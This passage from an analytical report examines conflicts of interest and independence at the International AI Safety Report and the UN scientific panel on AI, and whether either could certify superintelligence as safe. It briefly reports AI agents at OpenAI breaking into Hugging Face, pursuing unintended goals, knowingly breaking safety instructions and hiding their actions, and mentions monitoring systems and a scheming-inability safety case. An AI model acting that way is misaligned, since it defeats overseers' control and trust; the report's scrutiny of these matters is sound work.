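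No writer of the second edition lists an AI developer as an employer. Companies take part only as reviewers. Bengio and colleagues thank 18 of them, including the large AI developers, the consultancy Deloitte, and smaller firms such as Digital Umuganda in Rwanda.

Having developers comment on an assessment is sensible because they know things about their models that nobody else does. An engineer at Google could correct an error before publication, but the same engineer might also ask for milder wording about a risk. The writers can refuse such requests. Outsiders cannot check how often they do, because the edition credits companies without naming the employees who commented or publishing their comments.

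The boundary between companies and other reviewers is also rather loose:

- Bengio and colleagues list NASSCOM under civil society, although it is the trade association of India's technology industry.
- They thank about 70 informal reviewers without giving any affiliations. These include James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind.
- Five of the civil society reviewers, including the Alan Turing Institute and SaferAI, also employ members of the writing team, so their comments were not entirely external.

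In a certification process, the companies would be applicants or competitors of an applicant. They would have to supply evidence and should be able to correct mistakes in how it is described. Letting them comment privately on a draft verdict would be harder to defend, particularly if the public and rival companies could not see the comments.

### The chair's other posts

Yoshua Bengio holds several posts that could affect how people would receive a finding from him. In a commentary, Kahl lists most of the posts below and asks who checks how they interact.

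| Post | How it could bear on a finding about superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Chair of the report, with a last documented term to March 2026 | He would decide the wording |
| Founder of Mila | Mila employed the writers under the British contract |
| Founder of LawZero, a non-profit research organisation | LawZero is developing a method intended to make advanced AI safe |
| Co-chair of the UN panel | Governments might treat the panel's agreement as independent confirmation |
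| Adviser to the Alignment Project, a British-led research fund | The fund supports a LawZero project |
| Member of the EU's scientific panel on AI and chair of the group advising Canada's AI safety institute | Both bodies advise governments that would have to accept or reject the finding |

Bengio has not hidden these posts. The second edition lists LawZero and Mila alongside his university as his affiliations. Governments also have good reasons to want his advice. The Carnegie Endowment recommended shared advisers and experts to connect the report with a UN process, but warned that too much entanglement could slow or compromise the report.

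That recommendation makes sense for two assessments that should avoid contradicting each other by accident, but it is less suitable for a certificate. If Bengio led both bodies and both found superintelligence safe, a government would have fewer independent opinions than it appeared to have. The UN panel has had its own dispute over conflicts of interest, which *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) traces to the panel's links with funders of AI companies.

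#### LawZero and its funders

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with Mila's help. Press reports at the time put its initial funding at about US$30 million, from donors including the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence four months later. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and was an early investor in Anthropic, also donated. In September 2026 the Canadian and German governments promised LawZero C$300 million, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. The money will pay for researchers, computing power and an office in Berlin.

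LawZero's main project is Scientist AI, a system meant to monitor and restrain other AI systems. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can inspect the reasoning. LawZero trains the checking component to have as few goals of its own as possible, which should reduce the risk of deception.

If scientists came to believe that Scientist AI would make superintelligence safe, Bengio would be approving a method from his own organisation, LawZero. Most people would regard that as a serious conflict even if he earned nothing from it. If he approved a competitor's method, LawZero might lose attention and funding. LawZero also raises money because advanced AI remains dangerous, so he could appear to have an interest in delaying any positive finding. These interests could bias him for or against approval, so nobody could correct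 for them by assuming that he was too lenient or too strict.

According to BetaKit, LawZero says it is a non-profit so that it is "insulated from market and government pressures". It has no shareholders, but C$300 million from two governments is a large sum for a young organisation to depend on. Canada and Germany also each nominated a member of the report's advisory panel.

#### The Alignment Project

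The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute, funds research into making AI systems behave as people intend. The UK government named Bengio as one of the project's expert advisers when it launched in July 2025. According to the institute's current project page, the advisers "will guide the direction and research focus". The page lists Bengio's posts at his university and Mila but not his post at LawZero. It also introduces another adviser, Zico Kolter, as a Carnegie Mellon professor without mentioning that he sits on OpenAI's board. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* does mention his board seat.

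The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* names LawZero among the first 60 recipients. The official pages therefore confirm that Bengio has an adviser's seat and that LawZero, which he founded, received a grant, as Kahl describes. Kahl also says that Bengio leads the funded project, but the institute's announcement neither confirms nor contradicts this.

The selection process gives some reassurance. The institute shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, and expert reviewers and a "moderation board" then assessed the full proposals. The announcement does not name the board's members, but it describes no role for the advisers.

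A member of the House of Lords asked about this in October 2026. According to Kahl, the government replied that the advisers have "no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions". The government also disclosed that LawZero would receive up to £697,756 over 21 months for staff costs and overheads. The grant goes to LawZero, not to Bengio, and is less than 1% of what Canada and Germany later promised.

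According to Kahl, the government did not answer the part of the question about which interests the advisers declared and whether any of them stood aside. The advisers may have made full declarations and recusals that the minister chose not to describe. It is also unclear whether they helped decide what kinds of research the fund would support before the first call for applications, which came out the day the government announced their names. An adviser with no say over individual grants could still benefit from helping to write the criteria.

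The grant matters for the report mainly because the institute that awarded it also runs most of the secretariat. The report's host was funding an organisation founded by the report's chair, and it announced the grant in the month the second edition appeared. Some of the fund's money also comes from AI developers. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million total, and other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. A critic could therefore connect Bengio's organisation with the British government or with the AI companies, although the sums are small and the institute chose the recipients through open competition.

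No evidence has emerged that any of these ties influenced the report, and Kahl presents his points as questions for the institutions, not allegations against Bengio. Bengio does not seem to have replied publicly to the article. According to Kahl, the government said it did not publish the conflicts assessment for the Mila contract because the law requires only confirmation that officials carried one out.

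#### What Bengio could do about it

Bengio tries to keep his roles apart. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview about the second edition, he discussed the findings as chair and then answered some questions as a researcher. Speaking as a researcher, he argued that countries have a rational interest in an international agreement on AI. He replied "I really don't know" when asked whether anyone would solve the problem of keeping AI under human control in time.

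This helps readers distinguish the report's findings from the chair's opinions. It cannot remove a conflict, because he has the same commitments in both roles. Disclosing them more fully would probably be enough for the present report. For a safety certificate, he would have to recuse himself at least from any judgement about Scientist AI or a competing method, and such judgements might make up nearly all of a finding on superintelligence. The rules provide no deputy who could make the final decision in his place, so the practical choice would be to accept the conflict or appoint a different chair.

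### Contributors who signed the Statement

Bengio and three of the 2026 edition's 24 senior advisers, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Daron Acemoglu, signed the Statement on Superintelligence. Others named in the edition probably signed too, since these four are among the best-known signatories and nobody seems to have published a full comparison of the two lists.

The case for disqualifying signatories is partly about conflict of interest. The Statement would keep its ban in place at least until there is a broad scientific consensus on safety, so a signatory who helped to certify that consensus would be deciding whether the conditions of their own campaign had been met. Scientists who have publicly warned about a technology may also find it embarrassing to approve it, particularly if colleagues and donors still oppose it. A company that had spent billions on a system could hardly be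 expected to accept a refusal from people who had petitioned against building it.

However, a signature does not settle the later question. Someone who supported a ban in 2025 for lack of evidence can consistently support lifting it in 2040 if that evidence has arrived. In the terms of the Federal Trade Commission case, signatories have expressed a general view about superintelligence but have not judged a particular system or a future body of research. The situation would be different for a signatory who had said that no evidence could ever be sufficient.

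People who have studied superintelligence for years will usually have opinions about it, whether or not they signed anything. Two of the report's writers, David Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, co-wrote the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, which warns that people could lose influence over society as AI takes over more of their work. Sayash Kapoor, another writer, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, argued in an essay the same year that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread slowly, and they opposed drastic restrictions based on fears of superintelligence. Excluding the signatories while keeping Kapoor and Narayanan would tilt the body towards people who are less worried. Excluding all of them would reward scientists who kept their views private and leave a body that knew less about the arguments.

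A finding of safety would be more persuasive if known sceptics endorsed it. Suppose, for illustration, that a neutral expert approves 80% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones, so approval is eight times as likely when a system is safe. If a sceptical expert approves 60% of safe systems and 2% of unsafe ones, approval is 30 times as likely when a system is safe. The sceptic's refusal is weaker evidence of danger, because it is about 2.5 times as likely for an unsafe system as for a safe one, compared with 4.5 times for the neutral expert. This holds only if the sceptic responds to evidence, since someone who refused every system would provide no information.

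A committee can include signatories if it also includes people who disagree with them, but this balance is impossible when one person has the final say. Bengio's signature therefore matters more than Hinton's. The same complaint would apply to a certificate that depended on a single chair who was a prominent critic of the ban.

### Rules at other bodies

#### The climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, on which Britain modelled the report, had no conflict of interest policy for its first two decades. Critics then attacked its chair, Rajendra Pachauri, over his advisory work for banks and other companies. He replied that the fees went to the research institute he ran, and accountants who examined his finances found no evidence of personal gain. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, reviewed the panel's procedures and recommended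 a strict policy covering its leaders and authors. The panel adopted one in 2011.

The policy treats a strongly held view as a bias rather than a conflict of interest, and the panel manages bias by choosing author teams with a range of perspectives. Holding a view is not a conflict if the person does not stand to gain from it, so signing a petition would not disqualify an author.

The policy asks people to disclose significant non-financial interests, such as seats on the boards of non-profit and advocacy groups. Bengio would almost certainly have to disclose his position at LawZero. The forms are confidential, so people disclose their interests mostly to the panel, not to the public. In exceptional cases, someone whose conflict cannot be resolved may still take part if their contribution is unique and the panel can manage the conflict, but the panel must make that decision public. The International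 AI Safety Report could adopt much of this policy without changing what it does.

#### The European Medicines Agency

The European Medicines Agency evaluates drugs before the European Commission decides whether to allow their sale, so its work is closer to certification. It publishes its experts' and committee members' declarations of interests on its website and uses them to decide what each person may do. A current employee of a drug company cannot serve on its committees. Someone who led a drug's development can never help to evaluate that drug. A scientist with a weaker tie may be able to join a discussion but not vote.

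These rules have legal consequences. In March 2024 the EU's highest court annulled the refusal to authorise Hopveus, a proposed treatment for alcohol dependence, partly because an expert whom the European Medicines Agency had consulted had ties to a rival product. The agency had known about the ties and considered them acceptable. Doubt about the expert's impartiality was enough for the court, which did not find that the drug worked or that the expert had given bad advice.

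A certifier of superintelligence could face a similar challenge from a company whose system it had refused to certify. If the expert advice had come from someone at LawZero, the company could argue that the expert was developing a rival approach. The certifier might then lose in court any benefit it had gained from consulting the most knowledgeable person.

#### The cancer agency and glyphosate

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, excludes experts with conflicts of interest more than the other two bodies do. Its working groups assess the strength of the evidence that something causes cancer. Experts with relevant conflicts cannot join as full members, but the agency may admit them as "invited specialists", who can share their knowledge but may not chair the meeting, write the sections that interpret the cancer data or take part in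 the final evaluation. Companies can send observers. The invited specialist role would suit AI developers' engineers, who could explain a system to the people judging it without taking part in the decision.

The agency faced a bitter dispute despite its strict exclusions. In March 2015 a group of 17 experts classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Monsanto, which sold glyphosate as Roundup, rejected the finding. In November the European Food Safety Authority concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people.

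Critics focused on Christopher Portier, an invited specialist who also worked part-time for the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group. Soon after the meeting, he agreed to be a paid consultant to lawyers preparing claims over glyphosate. He denied that money had influenced his views, and as an invited specialist he had no part in the final evaluation. Critics also objected that the group's chair, Aaron Blair, knew of unpublished data that showed no link between glyphosate and cancer. Blair had followed the agency's rules, which allow only published or publicly available evidence to be considered. Monsanto had its own interests, and internal documents released in court suggested that its employees had helped write supposedly independent research on glyphosate.

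The dispute had such high stakes partly because a California law, which the cancer agency did not control, gave the agency's assessment some of the force of a certificate. The state's rules on toxic chemicals require it to list substances that the agency identifies as causing cancer, and it added glyphosate in 2017. Companies would normally have had to warn customers, but federal courts blocked the warning for glyphosate.

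A legislature that tied a ban on superintelligence to the International AI Safety Report would do much the same, with far more money at stake. Its opponents could examine every contributor's past employers, grants and petitions, as Monsanto's defenders did with Portier and Blair. They could also examine what contributors did afterwards. If a writer joined an AI company a month after its system was approved, a declaration of interests signed before the decision would reassure few people.

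## The UN scientific panel on AI as a different design

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does much the same work as the International AI Safety Report. It summarises research for governments and makes no policy recommendations, and Yoshua Bengio is one of its two co-chairs. But its 40 members serve fixed terms, promise to take no instructions from governments and decide as a group what to publish. Its first nine months give some idea of which of the report's weaknesses a different structure can fix.

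### From a resolution to 40 members

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325, 2025) created the panel on 26 August 2025. No country called for a vote on the resolution. The panel must produce an annual report and may also issue "thematic briefs", shorter papers on subjects of its choice. Its work covers only non-military AI, which would limit any finding on superintelligence because armed forces would probably want to use such a system.

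The UN recruited members through an open call from 25 September to 31 October 2025. According to its *FAQ*, it received over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries. Governments could nominate people, but the selectors only had to give those nominations "due consideration" alongside expertise, discipline, region and gender. No more than two members share a nationality.

The reviewers came from the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, according to the UN's *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. Secretary-General António Guterres then proposed a single list of 40 candidates. On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed all of them by 117 votes to 2, for terms ending on 11 February 2029. The UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial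 Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the United States and Paraguay voted against and that Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote.

Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, Andrei Neznamov. Ukraine's representative alleged that he had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and could therefore have a conflict of interest. Because the General Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not vote against him alone.

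The UN panel's members come from 37 countries. Eight members are from Africa, whereas the report's advisory panel has three African nominees. The UN panel also has members from Russia and Pakistan, which have no nominee on the advisory panel.

Governments could have kept much more control over the panel. An early draft of the resolution had two bodies, a committee of 40 individuals elected by the General Assembly and a committee of 20 experts chosen by the Secretary-General. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed replacing the larger committee with the Oxford initiative's council of member states. They also proposed excluding anyone who currently worked for a government or company, or earned significant consulting fees from one, from the expert committee. The final design has neither the council of states nor the bar on company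 employees.

This resulted partly from a disagreement between richer and poorer countries. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN, describes the talks in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to give the panel some guidance on its administration and play a larger part in nominating experts. The richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

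### The American objection

The United States requested the vote in February. Its representative registered a "strong objection" to the panel, "with sovereignty in mind". She called the panel, and the forum where governments discuss its findings, a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that she said will determine economic and strategic competition.

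AP (2026) identifies the speaker as Lauren Lovelace and also quotes her as saying that the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also complained of "the non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel's members.

The complaint about authority is weak because the panel cannot make or enforce rules. It would be much stronger if a law gave the panel's findings legal effect, as a certificate would. The worry about authoritarian influence has some basis, since a scientist in an authoritarian state may find it hard to refuse an instruction, whatever they have promised. However, only two of the 40 members are Chinese and one is Russian. The complaint about transparency is partly fair. The UN published its criteria, but they are too broad to explain how the reviewers narrowed 2,600 applications to 40 names.

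Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, a retired professor at the University of Colorado, became members of the UN panel despite the American vote. By contrast, the report's advisory panel lost its American member when the United States withdrew. Appointing people in a personal capacity kept American expertise on the UN panel, but it did not commit the United States to the findings.

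### The missing rules of procedure

The resolution left it unclear how the panel would adopt its working rules. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. The UN's climate panel (the IPCC) and its biodiversity counterpart each have a plenary of all member states, which sets the rules for handling conflicts of interest, preparing reports and making decisions. On the AI panel, the two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs set these rules.

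When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members, the British representative urged them to agree on and publish how they would write reports, use evidence and manage disagreements. This was good advice, but the UK had not published a replacement for its own expired rules.

The UN panel does not seem to have published its rules either, but some of its practice is public. On 3 March 2026 the members elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. In its preliminary report that July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that its members are "experts on mission", a UN status with its own code of conduct. Each has promised not to seek or accept instructions about the work from any government or other source, which would include an employer. The UN also requires them to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict.

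The UN panel's preliminary report represents a "broad consensus" among the members, none of whom has to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous". This statement defines how much support the findings have, but it gives no threshold, so readers cannot tell whether two members or fifteen disagreed with a finding. The International AI Safety Report's 2024 rules are better in this respect, because they at least allow a member of its advisory panel to have an objection printed.

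### Staff and donors

Governments had not wanted the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat alone, according to Oweke. UN bodies were competing for donors and for responsibility over AI, so governments preferred to draw on several of them. Guterres nevertheless put Amandeep Gill, the UN under-secretary-general for digital and emerging technologies, in charge of coordinating the secretariat.

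The preliminary report names 21 people in the secretariat. Gill's office supplied nine of them, including all the staff for fundraising and communications. Another nine were rapporteurs from bodies such as UNESCO and the UN human rights office. The remaining three, from the United Nations University, helped with editing and drafting. They answer to the panel on the substance and language of its texts, and to the university only for administrative matters. The International AI Safety Report has no published rule of this kind for the British officials who coordinate its edits.

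The General Assembly gave the panel no money of its own, and in its resolution asked the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources". When Guterres presented his list at a press conference, a journalist pointed out that the UN was warning it could run out of money by July. Guterres replied that he was sure he would find funds for a purpose of global interest, according to the UN transcript.

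The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy, then contributed money or help in kind. The secretariat acknowledges that the panel could not have done its work without them. Having four donors is safer than the International AI Safety Report's reliance on the UK, because losing one need not stop the work. But all four give voluntarily, and the preliminary report does not state how much each gave or on what conditions.

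### Criticisms of its independence

#### The Umeå proposals

A week after the preliminary report came out, five researchers at the AI Policy Lab of Umeå University in Sweden questioned whether the panel had shown itself to be independent of governments and companies. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, stress that they have no evidence of capture. Their complaint is that the panel asks for trust without showing why it deserves it. They make five proposals:

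- The panel should publish its method for reaching conclusions, including what counts as consensus and how it treats minority views.
- It should publish summaries of its meetings, the evidence it receives and its replies to expert comments.
- Where members disagree, it should set out the competing positions and state how strong the evidence is for each.
- The UN should publish every member's interests and every donor's amounts and conditions, and a standing committee should handle conflicts and recusals.
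- Donors should pay into a common pool, and a firewall should separate the panel's scientific work from its secretariat.

The researchers address the first three to the panel and the last two to the member states and the UN Secretariat. They disclose that one of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Their publisher, Tech Policy Press, discloses that it has received grants from the Omidyar Network.

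The panel does not seem to have answered the researchers directly, but some published material addresses part of their criticism. The researchers thought it unclear whether governments could filter the panel's findings as they do at the IPCC. According to the United Nations, the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval" and the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. The members' pledge and the arrangement for the drafting staff also protect both groups from instructions. None of this meets the demand for an itemised list of interests and donations, or explains how the panel chose its priorities.

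Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel warns about developers assessing their own systems but relies heavily on evidence from developers or organisations close to them. For example, *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the personal blog flyingpenguin, traces the panel's claims about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to two Anthropic web pages and a post by Mozilla, which had taken part in Anthropic's programme for the model. The UK AI Security Institute had tested the same model in April, so the panel could have looked for evidence from outside the company. Some of the preliminary report's other figures on AI progress come from research organisations that do not build models.

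#### Members who work for technology companies

Oweke counts four of the 40 members as working mainly for large American technology companies. He therefore doubts that the panel can stay free of the industry's influence, and notes that some of these companies are accused of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research. SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*, a Slovak news report, names Joëlle Barral, a research director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a scientist at a Microsoft laboratory.

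Barral is French and Tadesse is Ethiopian, so the limit of two members per nationality doesn't limit how many members work for American companies. The UN requires all members to serve in a personal capacity and disclose their interests. This would stop a company from openly instructing a member, but the member would still depend on the company for a salary. The International AI Safety Report is stricter about employment, since no writer of its second edition lists an AI developer as an employer.

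Four members could easily be outvoted on most questions, and their knowledge of how companies build models is valuable for an assessment. But they would have a conflict of interest in judging whether superintelligence is safe if their employers were asking for permission to build it. Without published rules on recusal, nobody outside the panel knows whether the four would take part in that judgment.

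#### The Byline Times investigation

In September 2026 the British newspaper Byline Times published an investigation by Ahmed alleging that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies the panel has assessed. According to the headline, those companies are OpenAI and Anthropic, and the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

In conceding a conflict of interest, the UN did not necessarily accept that the conflict had changed any finding, and Ahmed's headline does not claim that it had. But the concession strengthens the case for publishing interests and donations in full, as the Umeå researchers had proposed two months earlier. Readers could then judge which ties matter.

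### A finding in ten weeks

The panel works quickly. Its members wrote the preliminary report in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. A full IPCC assessment cycle takes six or seven years. The UN had promised an annual report for July 2026, and the panel called this one "preliminary", acknowledging that wider consultation with outside experts was still to come.

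The panel moved faster still after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an attack that OpenAI's technical report dates to 11–13 July 2026. Ten weeks later, on 21 September, the panel released its first thematic brief, on what the incident meant for human control of AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, summarises the argument. Researchers had warned that control could fail when an AI system has a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it and surroundings that allow it, and all three came together at OpenAI. This happened partly because people had neglected basic cybersecurity, but the panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are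 doing.

The panel concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can reliably control AI agents. It was careful neither to predict a severe loss of control nor to treat the uncertainty as a sign that the systems will remain controllable. The press release uses stronger language in places, such as describing the traditional model of safeguarding as "unravelling".

It is hard to tell how much review the brief received. The panel issued it as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. That label refers to editing, so the science may still have been reviewed. But the press release mentions no outside reviewers, and according to Oweke, thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

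This was probably a sensible trade for a warning. If the panel had overstated the danger, governments might have overspent on precautions for a few months before the panel could correct itself in its next publication. A finding that superintelligence is safe could not be rushed like this, because a company might act on it before anyone found a mistake.

### The two bodies compared

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
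|---|---|---|
| Appointment | A British minister chose the chair, who chooses the writers. Governments nominate the advisory panel. | The General Assembly appointed 40 people from the Secretary-General's list. They elected their co-chairs. |
| Tenure | Advisers have no set term. The chair's last documented term ended in March 2026. | Three years, until February 2029 |
| Capacity | Documents describe advisers as both representatives and independent experts. | Personal, with a promise to refuse instructions |
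| Control of content | The chair has the final say. | The members decide together, under rules they have not published. |
| Host | UK AI Security Institute, with a team at Mila | UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, with staff from other UN bodies |
| Money | UK government | Three governments, a private fund and existing UN resources |

The UN panel is clearly stronger on tenure and on the capacity in which its members serve. A member who supports an unwelcome finding keeps the seat until 2029, and readers know that members are not supposed to speak for a government. The panel is also responsible for publishing its own work, whereas the British government might be able to delay an edition of the report.

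The UN panel's appointment process is broader but still depends heavily on one person. The General Assembly could accept or reject the Secretary-General's 40 names, and governments that disliked a few of them had little choice but to accept the rest. All 40 terms end on the same day, so a later Secretary-General could propose a completely new panel. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Guterres is stepping down after ten years. His successor will draw up the next list if the procedure stays the same.

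The comparison is less one-sided on control of content. The UN panel spreads decisions across 40 people, which makes it harder for a company or government to get a false finding by persuading one of them. However, the chair of the International AI Safety Report is publicly responsible for its wording, whereas the UN panel has not explained who settles disputes among its members.

The UN panel has no more right to inspect AI models than the report's writers do. Its mandate is to synthesise existing research, so moving the question of superintelligence from the report to the panel would bring in more countries without giving the experts better evidence.

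### Bengio and the value of a second opinion

The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report share some of the same people, which could make the panel less useful to a government seeking a second opinion on one of the report's findings. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel. Gill coordinates the UN panel's secretariat and sits on the report's advisory panel as the UN's nominee. Germany helps to fund the UN panel and, with Canada, has promised money to Bengio's LawZero.

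Suppose, using invented figures, that each body would mistakenly approve 10% of unsafe systems. If their mistakes were independent, both would approve only 1% of them. But if the two bodies relied on the same person's judgement in half of all cases, and so reached the same verdict, and their mistakes were independent in the rest, both would approve 5.5%. The second body would then catch 45% of the first body's mistakes instead of 90%.

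It is unclear how much the two bodies overlap. Bengio is one of the UN panel's 40 members and has a co-chair from a different profession. No published rule gives him the final say there, although the co-chairs play an important part in writing the rules. The two bodies' ideas also overlap, as both the report's second edition and the UN panel's preliminary report describe the difficulty facing policymakers as an "evidence dilemma". The phrase probably came to the UN panel from people who had worked on the report, although it is apt enough that the two groups could have chosen it independently.

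A government is most likely to count one opinion twice when the subject is loss of control, because both bodies cover it and Bengio has strong public views on it. He was also the first panel member quoted in the press release for the September brief.

The next annual report from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is due for a meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. The Geneva AI summit follows in June. If a third edition of the International AI Safety Report appears in time for Geneva and Bengio still chairs it, governments will receive two assessments within weeks of each other, both produced under his leadership.

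## Whether a certificate from the report would be trusted

Governments can receive two assessments from bodies with the same leader and ignore both. A certificate that ended a ban on superintelligence would work only if people accepted it, including those who had hoped for the opposite verdict. The case for expecting them to accept one from the International AI Safety Report has five premises and a conclusion:

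1. The report's authors are competent.
2. No interested party controls its content.
3. Those bound by the verdict accept the way the judges got their places.
4. The judges would say no when no is right and yes when yes is right.
5. The judges have a record that outsiders can check.
6. Therefore, people would accept the report's certificate.

The conclusion does not strictly follow, because people's trust in a body does not always depend on how careful it is. Airlines and passengers accepted the American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX until two of the aircraft had crashed. But if the premises are false, the certificate would not deserve acceptance, even if people accepted it.

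### Competence

The report's writers are well qualified to review research. Some of the best evidence for this comes from one of them, Sayash Kapoor, who thinks the AI debate moved too far towards speculation about existential risk. In *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, he told Ali that he valued the first full edition for showing a global consensus on AI risks among experts with "wildly different opinions".

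Kapoor also brought to the project the sceptical argument that people should judge a model by its "marginal risk", the danger it adds to what existing technology already allows. In 2023 a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed that a language model could help someone make a biological weapon, but Kapoor pointed out that all the information involved was also on Wikipedia.

A week after that edition appeared, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology made a more basic criticism in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). Dobbe draws on "system safety", an engineering discipline that treats safety as a property of machines, people and organisations together. On this view, a model that passes every laboratory test could still be dangerous in a hospital where nobody has the authority to override it.

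Dobbe objects that the report concentrates on technical fixes and that its writers did not explain how they chose which risks to include or whether their list was complete. He credits them with recognising the need for system safety, but notes that the executive summary omits this point.

Readers of an assessment can fill this gap by also reading Dobbe, but the gap would be much more serious in a certificate. If Dobbe is right, a group made up mainly of AI researchers would examine the model when it should examine the company, its staff and the places where people use the model.

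Probably no one yet has the skills a certifier would need, either. Google DeepMind wrote a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence, that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals while deceiving the people in charge. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers found important gaps when they held it to the standard needed for a decision to release the model. They attributed the gaps to the state of the field, not to Google DeepMind in particular. The International AI Safety Report's writers could be excellent scientists and still have no reliable method for judging a far more capable system.

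### Control and the choice of judges

No one is known to have dictated any of the report's text. That is enough for an assessment, because readers can check its sources. A certificate would need stronger protection against undue influence, because a single chair has the final say, he founded an organisation that is developing a safety method, and most of the secretariat works for a government that wants economic growth from AI.

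The report's assessment binds nobody, so the choice of judges hardly matters. The 2026 edition was published even though the United States declined to endorse it. If that edition had determined whether American companies could build superintelligence, the US government would have had good reason to contest a British minister's choice of chair.

### The record

Readers can compare the report's editions and look up the studies they cite. They will also be able to check some of the forecasts in it. For example, the second edition includes a forecast that, if progress continues at its recent pace until 2030, AI systems will complete well-defined software tasks that take engineers several days.

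But the report's record of summarising research well doesn't show that it would approve the right systems, because it has never approved any. Even a certifier with some experience would need a long record to be trusted. If it had approved five systems without a failure, its true failure rate could still be 45%, since at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of five successes in a row. To rule out a failure rate above 1% with the same confidence, it would need 299 approvals without a failure. Nobody could collect such a record with superintelligence if a single failure might be irreversible.

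### Whether the judges could give either answer

People on both sides of the argument over a ban have reason to doubt the scientists who would judge safety. Opponents may expect them never to certify superintelligence as safe, while supporters may fear that companies and governments would pressure them into doing so.

The report's history cannot show whether a certificate from it would be trusted, because refusing to certify superintelligence as safe is probably still right. In July 2026 Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has since left open whether safeguards designed today will work once AI agents can understand and plan around them. Until a system deserves approval,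 nobody can distinguish a careful judge from one who would refuse every system, because both would refuse now.

#### The fear that they would never say yes

Opponents of a ban can point to *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* in September 2026, in which the chair said that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks yet offer "no convincing technical solutions". He and several senior advisers also signed the call for a ban.

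But opponents have a better argument than the judges' opinions, which is that even a neutral judge who wanted to protect their reputation would keep asking for one more study. If a scientist approved a system that then escaped control, everyone would know who had made the mistake, but if they refused a safe system, the people who might have benefited from it, perhaps through a new medicine, would never find out.

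The best reply is that scientists who called for a halt in their own field have later helped to end it. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results could spread disease. Berg then helped to organise a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where most of those present agreed that all but the most dangerous experiments could go ahead, with precautions matched to the risk of each. The American authorities later relaxed their rules as evidence of safety accumulated.

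Asilomar shows that scientists who support a pause may later agree to end it. It is weaker evidence that they would do so for superintelligence, because many of the biologists wanted to do the experiments themselves and so stood to gain from ending the pause. They could also start with weakened bacteria in sealed laboratories and learn from small mistakes, which may not be possible with a system more capable than its examiners.

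Bengio's research at LawZero gives some further reassurance, because he would have little reason to develop a method for making advanced AI safe if he thought no evidence could ever be enough. He could reassure opponents more by stating in advance what results would change his mind. If a company then produced those results and he still refused a certificate, people could see that he had gone back on his word.

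#### The fear that they would give way

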